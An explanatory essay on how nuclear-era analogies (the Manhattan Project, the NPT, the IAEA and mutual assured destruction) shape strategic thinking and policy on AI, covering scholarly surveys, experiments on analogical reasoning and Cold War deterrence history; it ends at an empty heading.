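# Nuclear-Era Analogies in Strategic Thinking about AI: Oversimplification, Escalation and Securitisation

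## What do people mean when they compare AI to nuclear weapons?

The nuclear analogy means reasoning about artificial intelligence (AI) from the history, strategy or institutions of nuclear technology. Company executives, scientists, strategists and governments all use it, but they draw different recommendations from it, such as a state crash programme, a treaty, an international inspectorate, threats of retaliation, or safety rules for laboratories.

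People compare AI to many things besides nuclear weapons. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, mention a University of Cambridge list of 55 comparisons, and other writers have likened AI to electricity, the industrial revolution and contact with extraterrestrials. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, an article for the defence website War on the Rocks, judges that the nuclear comparison has prevailed over the others and now appears throughout government rhetoric, policy debate and news coverage. Understanding what people borrow from the nuclear era requires an outline of its history and a few terms of Cold War strategy.

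### From the first bomb to the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Physicists discovered nuclear fission in 1938. As Gibbons recounts in War on the Rocks, Albert Einstein signed a letter in August 1939, written by the physicist Leo Szilard, warning President Roosevelt that uranium research could lead to a new type of extremely powerful bomb and that Germany might be building one. The United States later set up the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. Its scientists tested one in the New Mexico desert in July 1945, and American aircraft dropped two more on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August.

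For a few years afterwards, governments discussed giving the technology up. The Baruch Plan, which the United States presented to the United Nations in 1946, would have handed fissionable raw materials and all dangerous nuclear activities to an international body. The Soviet Union rejected it. One explanation, which Hatz (2025) takes from Boudreaux and colleagues in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, is that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to fix the American lead in place. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. British and American weather aircraft collected radioactive traces of the test on paper filters, but according to an article from West Point's Modern War Institute, some senior American officials still did not want to believe it had happened.

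In his 1953 "Atoms for Peace" address, President Eisenhower proposed that states could have nuclear technology if they agreed not to make weapons with it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes peaceful uses and inspects nuclear sites, was founded in 1957. In October 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and in 1963 President Kennedy predicted that 15 to 25 states would have the bomb within a decade. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970, turned Eisenhower's bargain into law. It recognises five nuclear-armed states and obliges every other member to forgo the bomb, and IAEA inspectors check that they do.

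Nine states have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than Kennedy feared, but it is unclear how much of this is due to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A September 2026 article in *Foreign Affairs*, republished in Russian by the Azerbaijani outlet Minval Politika, attributes much of the restraint to American pressure, cost and domestic politics. It also points out that China and France, two of the five recognised nuclear powers, joined the treaty only in 1992.

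A body of strategic theory grew alongside the treaties. The strategist Bernard Brodie wrote in 1946 that the chief purpose of the American military had been to win wars, but from then on it must be to avert them. The way to do this was deterrence, which means persuading an actor not to do something by making it expect to lose more than it gains. Deterrence by punishment means threatening harm in return for an act, even if the act succeeds. For example, a state that cannot stop an incoming missile can still threaten to destroy the country that launched it. Deterrence by denial means making the act likely to fail, for example by defending a border well.

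Mutual assured destruction (MAD) is a condition in which each side can destroy the other even after being struck first. It depends on second-strike capability, meaning forces that can survive a first attack and retaliate, such as missile submarines hidden at sea. If both sides have such forces, a surprise attack gains nothing, because the victim would retaliate and destroy the attacker too.

### Several comparisons under one name

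People who want a government to pour money and talent into AI at wartime speed use the Manhattan Project as their model. Gibbons cites the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress and recommended a programme of this kind in its 2024 report, and Energy Secretary Chris Wright, who called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), President Trump's executive order of 24 November, calls for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". It directs the Department of Energy to join federal supercomputers, datasets and AI models into a platform for scientific research, and to try to have a first version working on at least one research problem within 270 days, subject to congressional funding. The order uses the comparison to convey urgency and state coordination, and does not call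 for a secret weapon.

Trump's order also opens with a "race for global technology dominance", which evokes an arms race, a contest in which each state builds because its rival is building. The comparison can be used to support opposite advice. Trump wants to win the race, but *AI for peace* (Diaz-Maurin, 2026) reports that Nobel laureates, scientists and religious leaders who met at the Vatican in July 2026 urged governments to halt "dual arms races" in nuclear weapons and AI.

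Some strategists apply nuclear deterrence theory to AI. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a regime modelled on mutual assured destruction in which states threaten to sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance. Others draw a historical comparison without adopting the doctrine. In a paper on international security, OpenAI suggested that the closest historical parallel may be the first years of the Cold War, when new technologies forced a rethinking of the security order that took decades and involved close calls and a good deal of luck.

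A different lesson, drawn from non-proliferation, is to keep the dangerous ingredient out of most hands. For AI, that ingredient is compute, the specialised chips and data centres needed to train and run models. Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has proposed an arrangement like the NPT under which only states with adequate domestic regulation could have powerful AI chips. Klyman and Piliero compare compute with enriched uranium because both are scarce physical inputs without which there is no end product, and they put the American and Chinese share of the world's compute at more than two-thirds. The parallel is weaker for a trained model, which consists of weights, the numbers fixed by training that determine how the model responds. Anyone who has the file of weights can copy it, so a developer who publishes the weights cannot take them back.

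People who compare AI to nuclear weapons to argue for international control usually have the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in mind. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the world may need "something like the IAEA" for AI, able to respond rapidly to changing circumstances (Independent on Saturday, *OpenAI's Altman says world urgently needs AI regulation*, 2026). *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2025) describes how easily one nuclear comparison leads to another. An interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he worried about ending up like J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the bomb's design and was later haunted by it. Hassabis answered this question about a scientist's conscience by recommending an international institution for AI, and gave the IAEA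 as an example.

Another version of the comparison likens today's AI researchers to Oppenheimer and the other atomic scientists, who were also alarmed by their own work. In 2023 leading AI researchers signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, has compared himself to Szilard and recommends Richard Rhodes's history of the making of the bomb to his employees, according to the *Foreign Affairs* article. Tallarita (2026), in *Why would anyone build it?*, used the same book to ask why physicists kept working on something they thought might wipe out humanity, and found their reasons "eerily similar" to those AI developers give now.

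Some people compare AI to nuclear power stations rather than weapons. David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned and argued that AI laboratories should run like nuclear plants, as Constantin (2026) reported in October in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*. Altman has likewise suggested an AI counterpart to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees American reactors. Both proposals aim to prevent accidents through ordinary domestic regulation. Ivo Daalder, a former American ambassador to NATO, draws a comparison closer to the weapons themselves. In *We Don’t Let Companies Own Nuclear Weapons. Why AI?*, he asks why governments forbid private firms to own nuclear weapons but let them build a technology that a leading chief executive thinks could threaten humanity.

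That chief executive is Amodei, and what he wrote is more conditional than many accounts of it. In June 2026, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* called cars, airplanes and drugs the best analogy for AI "at the current stage" and proposed testing and release rules like those for aircraft. He presented the nuclear comparison as a forecast, writing that the most powerful systems may, perhaps soon, look more like "weaponizable nuclear materials", but that policymakers should not get ahead of themselves. The Russian version of the *Foreign Affairs* article has him describing the most powerful models in those terms outright.

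### How scholars have used the comparison

Hatz, of Uppsala University, made the most systematic survey of academic comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons. She searched two citation databases, a preprint server and the open web for English-language articles, preprints and policy reports that combined "artificial intelligence" with nuclear terms such as "arms control", "IAEA", "nonproliferation" and "atoms for peace". She then read titles, abstracts and introductions, and followed up reference lists. She included 43 works whose main purpose was to offer insight into AI risk or governance and that drew explicitly on the nuclear domain, which she took to include Cold War rivalry more broadly.

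She left out works that discuss the analogy without engaging with a nuclear case or theory, works that make no recommendation about AI, and works that argue for extending existing law to particular uses such as AI-enabled weapons. Those rules are sensible for collecting lessons, but they also exclude most writers who think the comparison is a mistake and go no further. The 43 works therefore show how people use the analogy once they have decided it is worth using. They cannot show how many scholars accept it or how much it influences governments.

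Hatz sorts the works by the problem they address:

- **Early development and governance.** These authors study the years from the discovery of fission to the failure of the Baruch Plan. Katja Grace (2015) examined Szilard's attempts to persuade physicists to keep fission research secret, and Toby Ord (2022) showed how Soviet spies got through the security of the Manhattan Project.
- **International security and strategy.** MAIM is here, together with work on technology races and "Chips for Peace", Cullen O'Keefe's 2024 plan to share the benefits of AI among states that regulate it and to restrict essential inputs to those that stay outside.
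- **International institutions and agreements.** Most of the argument concerns whether an "IAEA for AI" could work and whether anyone could verify a treaty about software.
- **Domestic safety regulation.** The models are reactor regulators, liability law for nuclear operators and the reporting of accidents and near-misses. Hatz finds this the most recent group, and rather an optimistic one.

She concludes that the nuclear analogy is "not monolithic", and her categories support this. Accepting the reactor regulator as a model for AI gives a reader no reason to accept MAIM.

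Hatz also sees a shift over time. Early studies often focused on the 1940s, with their scientific warnings and improvised plans for control. More recent ones treat AI as a strategically important technology with civilian and military uses, and draw on later developments such as the IAEA, the NPT and the arms control treaties. Hatz suggests that AI's rapid development explains the shift, and that the most relevant analogy might change faster than researchers can study it. The trend is loose, however. She gives no count by year, and her examples overlap, since strategic studies of military AI appeared in 2016 and 2017 but Ord's work on the Manhattan Project appeared only in 2022. Official American rhetoric has not shifted in the same way, as Wright and Trump both invoked the Manhattan Project in 2025.

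### The charge against the comparison

Some critics think the nuclear analogy wastes effort, while others warn that it could be dangerous. Horowitz and Kahn think that a nuclear framework inflates expectations and distracts from practical rules for particular sectors. *Rethinking the Global AI Race* (2025), a commentary from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues that the Manhattan Project, the arms race and the moonshot all "point us toward the wrong goal" because AI has no finish line. *Today's AI Threat*, published by Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation, warns that equating AI with nuclear attack risks reviving the "all-or-nothing thinking" behind some of the most dangerous moments of the nuclear arms race.

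Spelled out, the graver charge is a chain of three claims:

1. Strategists and officials carry the logic of the Cold War over to AI. They reason about it in terms of deterrence, mutual destruction and races for a decisive weapon.
2. In doing so they drop differences between the two technologies on which that logic depended.
3. The policy that results is more escalatory or more securitised than it would otherwise have been.

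Escalation means an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict, intended or not. Securitisation is the process by which people come to accept an issue as an existential threat that justifies exceptional measures.

Quotations alone do not show that anyone has applied nuclear logic to AI. The Genesis order borrows a famous name, but MAIM borrows a theory of deterrence, including its assumptions about what rivals can see, threaten and survive. The charge applies much more to borrowing a theory than to borrowing a name.

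Critics of the analogy note that AI is a general-purpose technology, used across the whole economy like electricity, that it exists as software, that private companies lead its development, and that much of the harm it could do would come through code, deception or disruption rather than physical force. But a difference weakens the analogy only where the borrowed idea depends on the feature AI lacks. Chips emit no radiation, which matters to an inspector hunting for a hidden stockpile but not to an energy secretary who wants to convey urgency. Hatz goes further and argues that some uses of the comparison need no close likeness at all.

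The claim about policy is the hardest to establish because it is causal. The United States and China would be rivals in AI even without the nuclear analogy, and a government already set on racing may adopt the Manhattan Project afterwards as a convenient label. Critics therefore have to show that officials who think in nuclear terms choose differently from officials who do not. They also have to explain the proposals for an AI equivalent of the IAEA or the NPT, which draw on the same history but aim at restraint.

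## How can a historical analogy mislead decision-makers?

Historians and political scientists have searched the records of American foreign policy for evidence that reasoning from past cases changes decisions. Psychologists have looked for such evidence in experiments.

When people reason by analogy, they match parts of a familiar case to parts of an unfamiliar one and carry a conclusion across. Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), in *Metaphors We Think With*, asked 28 people how to deal with a real virus infecting a city or a real beast preying on one. Everyone who imagined a virus wanted to find its source and stop its spread, for example with a vaccine or hygiene campaigns. Everyone who imagined a beast wanted to catch it and then kill or cage it. If a politician calls crime a virus, a listener who accepts the match already has a policy in mind, which is to look for root causes. If the politician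 calls crime a beast, the listener thinks of police and prisons. In both cases the politician has offered no evidence about crime, and the listener's conclusion comes entirely from beliefs about viruses or beasts.

### Vietnam in 1965

In *Analogies at War* (1992), the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong used interviews and declassified documents to study how American officials decided to fight in Vietnam. He concluded that leaders use historical analogies both to reach decisions and to justify them to others. He found that analogies help officials define a situation, judge what is at stake and find a course of action. They also help officials assess whether each option will succeed, whether it is morally right and what dangers it carries.

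President Johnson's advisers used the Korean War to reason about Vietnam. In 1950 communist North Korea invaded the South, and an American-led force drove the invaders back until China entered the war. Officials who saw Vietnam as another Korea concluded that one state was attacking another, and that the credibility of American resistance to communism was at stake. They expected ground troops to succeed and thought sending them was right. They also feared too much force would bring China in again.

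In July 1965 Johnson refused to withdraw from Vietnam, but he also refused to call up the reserves or put the country on a war footing. He raised the American force from 75,000 to 125,000 and expected to send more in stages. Khong argues that the Korean analogy explains this middle course, because it gave officials both a reason to fight and a reason to limit the fighting. The Munich analogy explains only the decision to fight. At Munich in 1938 Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia, and he soon took more. A leader who had learned from this that concessions invite aggression would want to resist, but would have no particular reason to do so gradually.

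George Ball, a senior State Department official, instead warned of Dien Bien Phu, the 1954 battle in which Vietnamese communists defeated France and ended its rule. He had also listed the ways in which Vietnam differed from Korea, where the United States had a United Nations mandate, a stable ally and an open invasion to repel. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, argued in a memorandum to Johnson that the French war was not a useful analogy. Johnson's advisers, apart from Ball, gave much less scrutiny to the Korean analogy, which supported intervention.

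A sceptic could reply that the advisers had already made up their minds and cited Korea afterwards to justify their decision. Khong's best evidence against this is that they used the analogy in private as well as in speeches. But officials also try to persuade one another in private, and we cannot know what they would have decided in 1965 without the analogy. His study makes it likely that analogies affected how far and how fast Johnson escalated, but it is weaker evidence that Johnson would otherwise have stayed out.

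### Three ways to go wrong

*Learning From Yesterday, Today* (Blair, Lendway and Schwartz, 2024) summarises two of the main findings from older research on policymakers' careless use of history. The historian Ernest May wrote in 1973 that officials tend to seize on the first comparison that comes to mind without testing whether it fits. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1976 that people remember how an event turned out but pay little attention to why, so their lessons are "superficial and overgeneralized". A policy that came before a success then looks wise whether or not it caused the success.

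A historical analogy can mislead decision-makers when they overlook how the new case differs from the old one. *Thinking in Time* (1986), by May and Richard Neustadt, gives an example. Early in 1976 a soldier at Fort Dix in New Jersey died of a flu virus that scientists linked to the 1918 pandemic, which had killed about half a million Americans. President Ford launched a programme to vaccinate the whole country. More than 40 million people had been vaccinated when the government stopped the programme that December, after some of them developed a paralysing nerve disorder. The virus had not spread beyond the base, and no pandemic followed. Neustadt and May wanted officials to list similarities and differences before drawing any lesson.

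A historical analogy can easily mislead decision-makers because, as Shulman and colleagues (2025) explain, it works by stressing similarities and playing down differences. They add that sceptical audiences reject an analogy by stressing the differences. A determined critic can always find some, since no two cases are identical.

An analogy can also mislead by oversimplifying the historical case. An essay on AI and nuclear war published by CISAC argues that people who compare the two have in mind an early Cold War picture of sudden annihilation and ignore what scientists later learned about nuclear winter, in which the effects of a war spread through the climate and other global systems in complex and uncertain ways. The essay suggests that nuclear winter is the better comparison for AI, because AI is already disrupting societies through disinformation and polarisation.

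People also choose an analogy, often Munich, to justify a decision they have already made. Johnson invoked Munich against conciliation in Vietnam, and Vladimir Putin has invoked it to justify aggression against Ukraine, as Blair and colleagues note. In 2025, critics who feared the appeasement of Russia used the same analogy against Putin, and The Strategist's *Another Munich crisis?* used their argument to illustrate the limits of reasoning by analogy.

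Opinion surveys suggest that many people choose analogies to suit views they already hold. When Schuman and Corning asked Americans to choose an analogy for the Iraq war that began in 2003, 84% of Democrats chose Vietnam, compared with 41% of Republicans. *Historical analogies, generational effects, and attitudes toward war* (Schuman and Rieger, 1992) found that, before and during the 1991 war with Iraq, a person's generation affected whether they thought of the Second World War or of Vietnam. The analogy people chose was strongly related to whether they supported the war, but generation had only a weak effect on support. It is plausible that many people formed an opinion about the war first and then picked an analogy that agreed with it.

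Each mistake needs a different remedy. Someone who has overlooked how AI differs from nuclear weapons needs to learn about AI, while someone with an oversimplified view of the Cold War needs to learn more history. Neither lesson would change the mind of an official who had already decided to pursue an AI race.

### What the experiments found

Unlike the Vietnam records, experiments can test an analogy's effect by giving similar people the same problem and varying only the comparison. In 1981 the psychologist Thomas Gilovich gave Stanford students taking a course on international conflict an imaginary crisis in which a dictatorship threatened a small democracy. The descriptions differed only in irrelevant details. Some students read about refugees escaping in boxcars and a briefing in Winston Churchill Hall, while others read about refugees in small boats and a briefing in Dean Rusk Hall (Rusk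 was Johnson's secretary of state). Students who read the details recalling the Second World War recommended more forceful intervention than those who read the Vietnam details. Yet the two groups did not differ when asked how much the crisis resembled either war.

In the best-known experiments, Thibodeau and Boroditsky gave people a report on rising crime in an imaginary city, changing only whether it opened by comparing crime to a beast or a virus. In the original version, according to National Geographic's *Is crime a virus or a beast?*, about three-quarters of those who read the beast comparison proposed more policing or punishment, compared with 56% of those who read the virus one. Only 3% named the metaphor as an influence on their answer. *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, a 2013 follow-up by the same researchers, found that the metaphor affected even people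 who could not remember it.

A Dutch team then failed to reproduce the effect. Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, ran one experiment with 253 people in the Netherlands and three in the United States with 259, 252 and 1,026. They added a version that called crime a "problem", to compare both metaphors with plain language. The opening word made no significant difference in any of the four experiments. In the first two, they also asked people for their preferences before they read the text, and found that reading about crime moved people towards enforcement whichever version they read. The team acknowledged that the first three samples were too small to detect a slight effect, but the fourth was large enough.

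In *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015) replied that the failure depended on how the Dutch team had classified one of the five policy options, neighbourhood watch programmes. Steen and colleagues had counted it as enforcement, as Thibodeau and Boroditsky had done earlier, but new ratings showed that Americans now saw it as closer to social reform. With the option reclassified, the expected effect appeared in the Dutch team's largest experiment and in a new one with 526 people. In the combined data, 34.0% of people who read about crime as a beast chose enforcement, against 29.6% of those who read about it as a virus. Under the old classification, the difference was reversed, so the result is fragile even if there was a good reason to reclassify the option.

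The second new experiment avoided the problem by offering 521 people only two options, more police patrols or better education. Patrols were chosen by 61.0% of those who read about a beast and 53.4% of those who read about a virus. This is better evidence for an effect, though the effect is modest. In the same experiment, 70.7% of Republicans and 48.8% of Democrats chose patrols, so party affiliation made almost three times as much difference as the metaphor. FORRT's *Metaphors We Think With*, an entry in a catalogue of replication studies, lists a 2016 German-language study as a successful replication of the original.

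*Metaphorical framing in political discourse through words vs. concepts* (Brugman, Burgers and Vis, 2019) combined 91 studies of political metaphors, with 34,783 participants, and also found small effects. Compared with plain language, metaphors moved opinion by an average of 0.11 standard deviations, where 0.2 is conventionally considered small and 0.5 medium. The effect was 0.04 for metaphorical words alone and 0.22 for frames that applied a whole concept, such as treating an election as a military campaign. Metaphors changed people's beliefs more than their attitudes, and had no significant effect on what they intended to do. There were some signs that journals had favoured studies with larger effects, so the true averages could be lower.

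If these results carry over to AI, a strategy built on concepts from deterrence theory should influence its readers more than a passing mention of the Manhattan Project influences an audience.

Blair and colleagues ran the experiments closest to foreign policy, published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in December 2025. In three studies, 4,444 Americans read about imaginary crises set in 2030. In one, China builds a military base in Panama and the American president orders a naval blockade. Some participants also read that the president justified the blockade by citing the Cuban Missile Crisis. Other scenarios compared a Chinese invasion of Taiwan to Munich and mass killings in Myanmar to the Bosnian war. On average, an analogy raised the share of people who thought the president had chosen the best strategy by 7.4 percentage points. It raised favourable opinions of the president's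 qualities by 14.2 points.

However, people approved about as much when the president cited expert advice instead of a historical analogy. They approved less when he cited gut feeling than when he cited history. Analogies to Vietnam and to the Philippine–American War had no significant effect, probably because the president used them to argue against regime change in Iran, which did not directly support the limited strike he had chosen.

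In every scenario the president takes the same action with or without the analogy. The experiments therefore show that a historical comparison helps a leader win support for a policy, but they do not test whether it helps a leader choose one. Blair and colleagues expect officials to react much as the public does, but they did not test officials. None of these experiments compared AI with nuclear weapons, so they offer only a rough guide to how much that comparison might change people's minds.

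### The nuclear history behind the analogy

Officials who reason from the Cold War may know little about it. Jeffrey Record, in a paper on the Munich and Vietnam analogies, examined the possibility that later American leaders would base critical decisions on how they imagined the Cold War. Several familiar nuclear stories are more complicated than the lessons people draw from them.

Hatz found writers on AI drawing opposite lessons from the Baruch Plan of 1946. One is that rivals will never hand a decisive technology to an international body, and the other is that even a radical proposal can get a serious hearing. The details make either lesson harder to draw. The plan took its system of international control from an earlier American study, the Acheson–Lilienthal Report. Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the plan, added punishments for violators that no member of the Security Council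 could veto. The United States would give up its bombs only once the system was working. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, wanted a ban and the destruction of existing bombs first, with controls later. In July, during the talks, the United States tested two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll. The Soviet Union was already building its own. At the end of December the United Nations commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but without Soviet consent it went no further.

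Historians give several reasons for the failure besides Soviet suspicion of the American lead. Zaidi and Dafoe, whose work Hatz reviews, point to rising Cold War tension, concern for national sovereignty, excessive secrecy and political manoeuvring in Washington. These explanations have different implications for AI. If Stalin was determined to have the bomb whatever the terms, the episode offers little guidance on how a rival would respond to a fairer offer. If the terms put him off, a proposal that did not favour the leading country might do better. Because all these causes were present at once, a single failure cannot show which was decisive.

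American war plans never matched the popular account of mutual assured destruction, in which each superpower aims missiles at the other's cities and relies on the threat to deter attack. The first unified plan, in force from 1961, provided for more than 3,000 nuclear weapons to strike military targets as well as cities in the Soviet Union, China and Eastern Europe. In 1962 Defense Secretary Robert McNamara said that the main target in a nuclear war should be the enemy's forces, not its civilians. He later adopted "assured destruction", the ability to destroy a set share of Soviet population and industry after absorbing an attack, but he used it mainly to decide how many weapons were enough, and military sites still dominated the target lists. Donald Brennan popularised the acronym MAD in 1969 to criticise the idea. In 1974 President Nixon ordered planners to prepare more limited options,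 and in 1980 President Carter put more weight on striking Soviet leaders and forces.

Planners also tried to escape mutual vulnerability. Austin Long and Brendan Green showed in 2015 that the United States had worked hard to track Soviet missile submarines and mobile missiles, the forces that were supposed to guarantee Soviet retaliation. The two governments came closest to accepting their vulnerability in 1972, when they agreed to limit missile defences, but both kept building weapons that could destroy the other's missiles.

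MAD could still have been real despite this. Jervis argued that it was a condition governments lived under while looking for a way out, because each side could destroy the other and no targeting plan could change that. People who want a similar arrangement for AI can still appeal to this condition, but the superpowers are not an example of governments that accepted mutual vulnerability and stopped competing.

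The Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962 is the analogy most distorted by simplification. Kennedy imposed a blockade, but he also secretly promised to remove American missiles from Turkey. In the familiar story, which omits this promise, Kennedy stood firm and Khrushchev backed down. Kennedy did not tell his vice-president, Lyndon Johnson, about the promise, and Johnson later made the Vietnam decisions of 1965. Johnson's generation of officials could therefore learn from Cuba that firmness had worked, without knowing about the concession.

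The crisis was also more dangerous than Kennedy knew. On 27 October a Soviet crew in Cuba shot down an American U-2 spy plane without Moscow's approval, and another U-2 strayed into Soviet airspace. The same day American destroyers dropped practice depth charges to force up a Soviet submarine, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By one crew member's account, the captain wanted to arm the torpedo and a fellow officer, Vasili Arkhipov, talked him out of it, though other accounts differ on the details. Americans learned only some thirty years later that Soviet troops on the island had short-range nuclear weapons to use against an invasion.

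In 1983 the danger came from misread signals. On 26 September a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he doubted that anyone would start a nuclear war with only five. Sunlight on clouds had triggered the alarm. That November NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in the exercise Able Archer 83, and Soviet commanders put some aircraft in East Germany and Poland on higher alert. A presidential advisory board concluded in 1990 that the United States might unknowingly have come close to provoking a war. The historian Simon Miles disputed this in 2020, arguing that Soviet leaders had never really expected an attack.

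A pessimist would say the world survived these episodes because particular officers had good judgement. An optimist would say the officers were careful because they knew what a nuclear war would be like, which is how deterrence is supposed to work. The optimist's explanation is more convincing for Kennedy and Khrushchev, whose messages show both men looking for a way out because they feared nuclear war, than for Petrov, who had to decide whether a computer was wrong.

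The absence of nuclear war is weak evidence that deterrence was safe. Suppose the chance of nuclear war between the superpowers was *p* every year. The chance of avoiding one for the 42 years from the first Soviet test in 1949 to the end of the Soviet Union in 1991 is then (1 − *p*)^42.

| Yearly risk of nuclear war | Chance of 42 years without one |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 96% |
| 1% | 66% |
| 2% | 43% |
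| 5% | 12% |

Someone who began by thinking a 0.1% and a 2% yearly risk of nuclear war equally likely should, after 42 years without one, give the lower figure a probability of only about 69%. This assumes a constant risk, although 1962 was clearly more dangerous than most years, but it shows that one peaceful outcome is weak evidence about how large the risk was. There is also a selection effect, because a nuclear war that killed most of humanity would have left far fewer people to study this history, so those who do study it were always likely to find that deterrence had held.

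Zaidi and Dafoe likewise warn that the nuclear era is a single case and that the surviving record may be biased. Other nuclear rivals add a little evidence. The Soviet Union and China fought on their border in 1969, and India and Pakistan fought in Kashmir in 1999, and neither conflict became nuclear. But these cases are few and differ from one another. Scholars also disagree about what kept the peace between the superpowers. John Mueller argued in 1988 that nuclear weapons were largely irrelevant, because the memory of two world wars and satisfaction with the postwar settlement would have prevented a third world war anyway.

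The claim that deterrence "worked" is therefore well supported in the narrow sense that fear of nuclear war made leaders more cautious in at least one crisis where historians can follow their reasoning. The record does not show that deterrence was reliable, or that it would have lasted another forty years. Deterrence also could not protect either side from a false alarm. Each superpower kept forces ready to retaliate in order to frighten the other, and that readiness made the false warning Petrov received dangerous.

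## What made nuclear deterrence work, and does AI meet the same conditions?

Fear of nuclear war made Kennedy and Khrushchev careful in 1962, but a leader can fear war without knowing which acts would start one. A state deters a rival only if the rival knows what it must not do, expects the victim to detect the act and identify who did it, and believes the consequences will outweigh the gain. Many of the strategists who worked out these conditions in the 1950s and 1960s were at the RAND Corporation, a think tank that advised the US Air Force.

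### How nuclear weapons met the conditions

A deterrent threat has to forbid something recognisable. *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of the economist Thomas Schelling's 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, observes that the preparations behind a threat often show what it forbids. It was clear, for example, what the Western garrison in West Berlin was there to resist. Where there is no clear line, an adversary can advance in steps too small to provoke a response. Schelling compared this to a child told not to go in the water, who dips his feet, then stands, then wades, until his parents are calling to him not to swim out of sight. Nuclear weapons leave little room for this, because a state has either exploded one or it has not.

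Deterrence also requires the victim to notice the act and know who did it. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) argues that launch-detection satellites and forensic analysis of nuclear material meant that nobody could expect to get away with a nuclear attack. In October 1962 Kennedy assigned blame in advance by announcing that the United States would regard any nuclear missile launched from Cuba against a country in the Western Hemisphere as a Soviet attack. False alarms like Petrov's were a danger, but nobody feared that a real attack would go unnoticed.

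Owning nuclear weapons was not enough to deter an attack. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, Albert Wohlstetter (1958) rejected the common belief that a few would do. A journalist had suggested that ten American bombers with hydrogen bombs could deter a Soviet Union with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter replied that even in strong shelters at ten separate bases, each bomber had about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving. He wrote that a retaliatory force had to do six things: operate safely and affordably in peacetime, survive the attack, receive the order to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get through the air defences, and destroy its targets despite shelters and evacuation. He doubted that the American force of the early 1960s would manage all six.

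In *Mutual Deterrence*, a September 1967 speech, Defense Secretary McNamara (1967) listed 1,000 Minuteman missiles in underground launchers, 656 launchers on 41 submarines and about 600 long-range bombers. The forces on alert carried more than 2,200 weapons. He said 400 of them would destroy over a third of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry.

According to Arms Control Wonk (2011), a blog on nuclear policy, McNamara also defined how much damage was enough, first as destroying 25 to 30 percent of the Soviet population and two-thirds of industry, and later as 20 to 25 percent of the population and half of industry. His analysts calculated that 100 one-megaton warheads would kill about 37 million people, or 15 percent of the population, and destroy 59 percent of industry. Two hundred warheads would kill 21 percent of the population and destroy 72 percent of industry, and each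 additional warhead would add less damage than the one before.

Such calculations were possible because cities do not move, so an analyst could estimate a fairly constant number of fixed targets and match them to deliverable weapons (Leitenberg, 2026). The threshold itself was less rigorous, and nobody could check it against what Soviet leaders feared. The U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* quotes two of McNamara's former officials, who called the threshold a "judgment" that the President, Congress and apparently the public had accepted. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In the Shadow of MAD* describes it as a set of arbitrary assumptions that McNamara's staff made while looking for a ceiling on the Air Force's requests.

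Credibility was the condition that nuclear weapons met least well, especially when a state made threats on behalf of an ally. Schelling remarked that nobody doubted American troops would defend California, but that he had heard Frenchmen doubt whether American missiles would strike Russia if Russia attacked France. Zagare (2023) finds a contradiction in the theory itself, which assumes that leaders are rational when someone is deterring them and irrational when they are deterring someone else. Retaliation after an attack protects nothing and invites more destruction. Brodie acknowledged this in 1959, when he wrote that the enemy must expect us to be "vindictive and irrational if he attacks us".

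Schelling's remedy was to give up the freedom to back down. An army that burns the bridge behind it has to fight, and the enemy must plan accordingly. Similarly, the United States stationed troops near the border in Europe as a trip-wire, so that an invasion would kill Americans and make it hard for Washington to stay out.

The political scientist Glenn Snyder, who distinguished deterrence by punishment from deterrence by denial, explained why doubtful threats could still work. According to Yamashita's summary in *Glenn Snyder's Deterrence Theory and NATO's Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War*, punishment generally combines a low probability of retaliation with great damage, while denial combines a high probability with less damage. Soviet leaders could doubt that Washington would retaliate for an attack on France and still find the risk intolerable.

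Snyder also identified a side effect, which Jervis later set out as the stability–instability paradox. Because neither side was likely to start an all-out nuclear war, each was relatively free to provoke the other at lower levels of violence. Nuclear deterrence therefore never covered most of what the superpowers did to each other. This matters for AI because many of the acts that now worry governments fall well below the level of nuclear war.

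Deterrence also depended on two conditions that get less attention. First, Schelling insisted that every threat needs a matching assurance. "One more step and I shoot" deters only if the other person believes that stopping will save him. If a state expects an attack whatever it does, the threat gives it a reason to attack first. Second, the Cold War had two main players, who had decades to study each other. In *Deterrence: From Cold War to Long War* (2008), a review of six decades of RAND research, Austin Long judged that the lessons of that research apply best to a rival of comparable power, less well to regional powers and least well to armed groups that are not states. *Waltzing into Uncertainty* lists new technologies and the growing number of powers among the pressures on the older framework.

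### Three uses of AI

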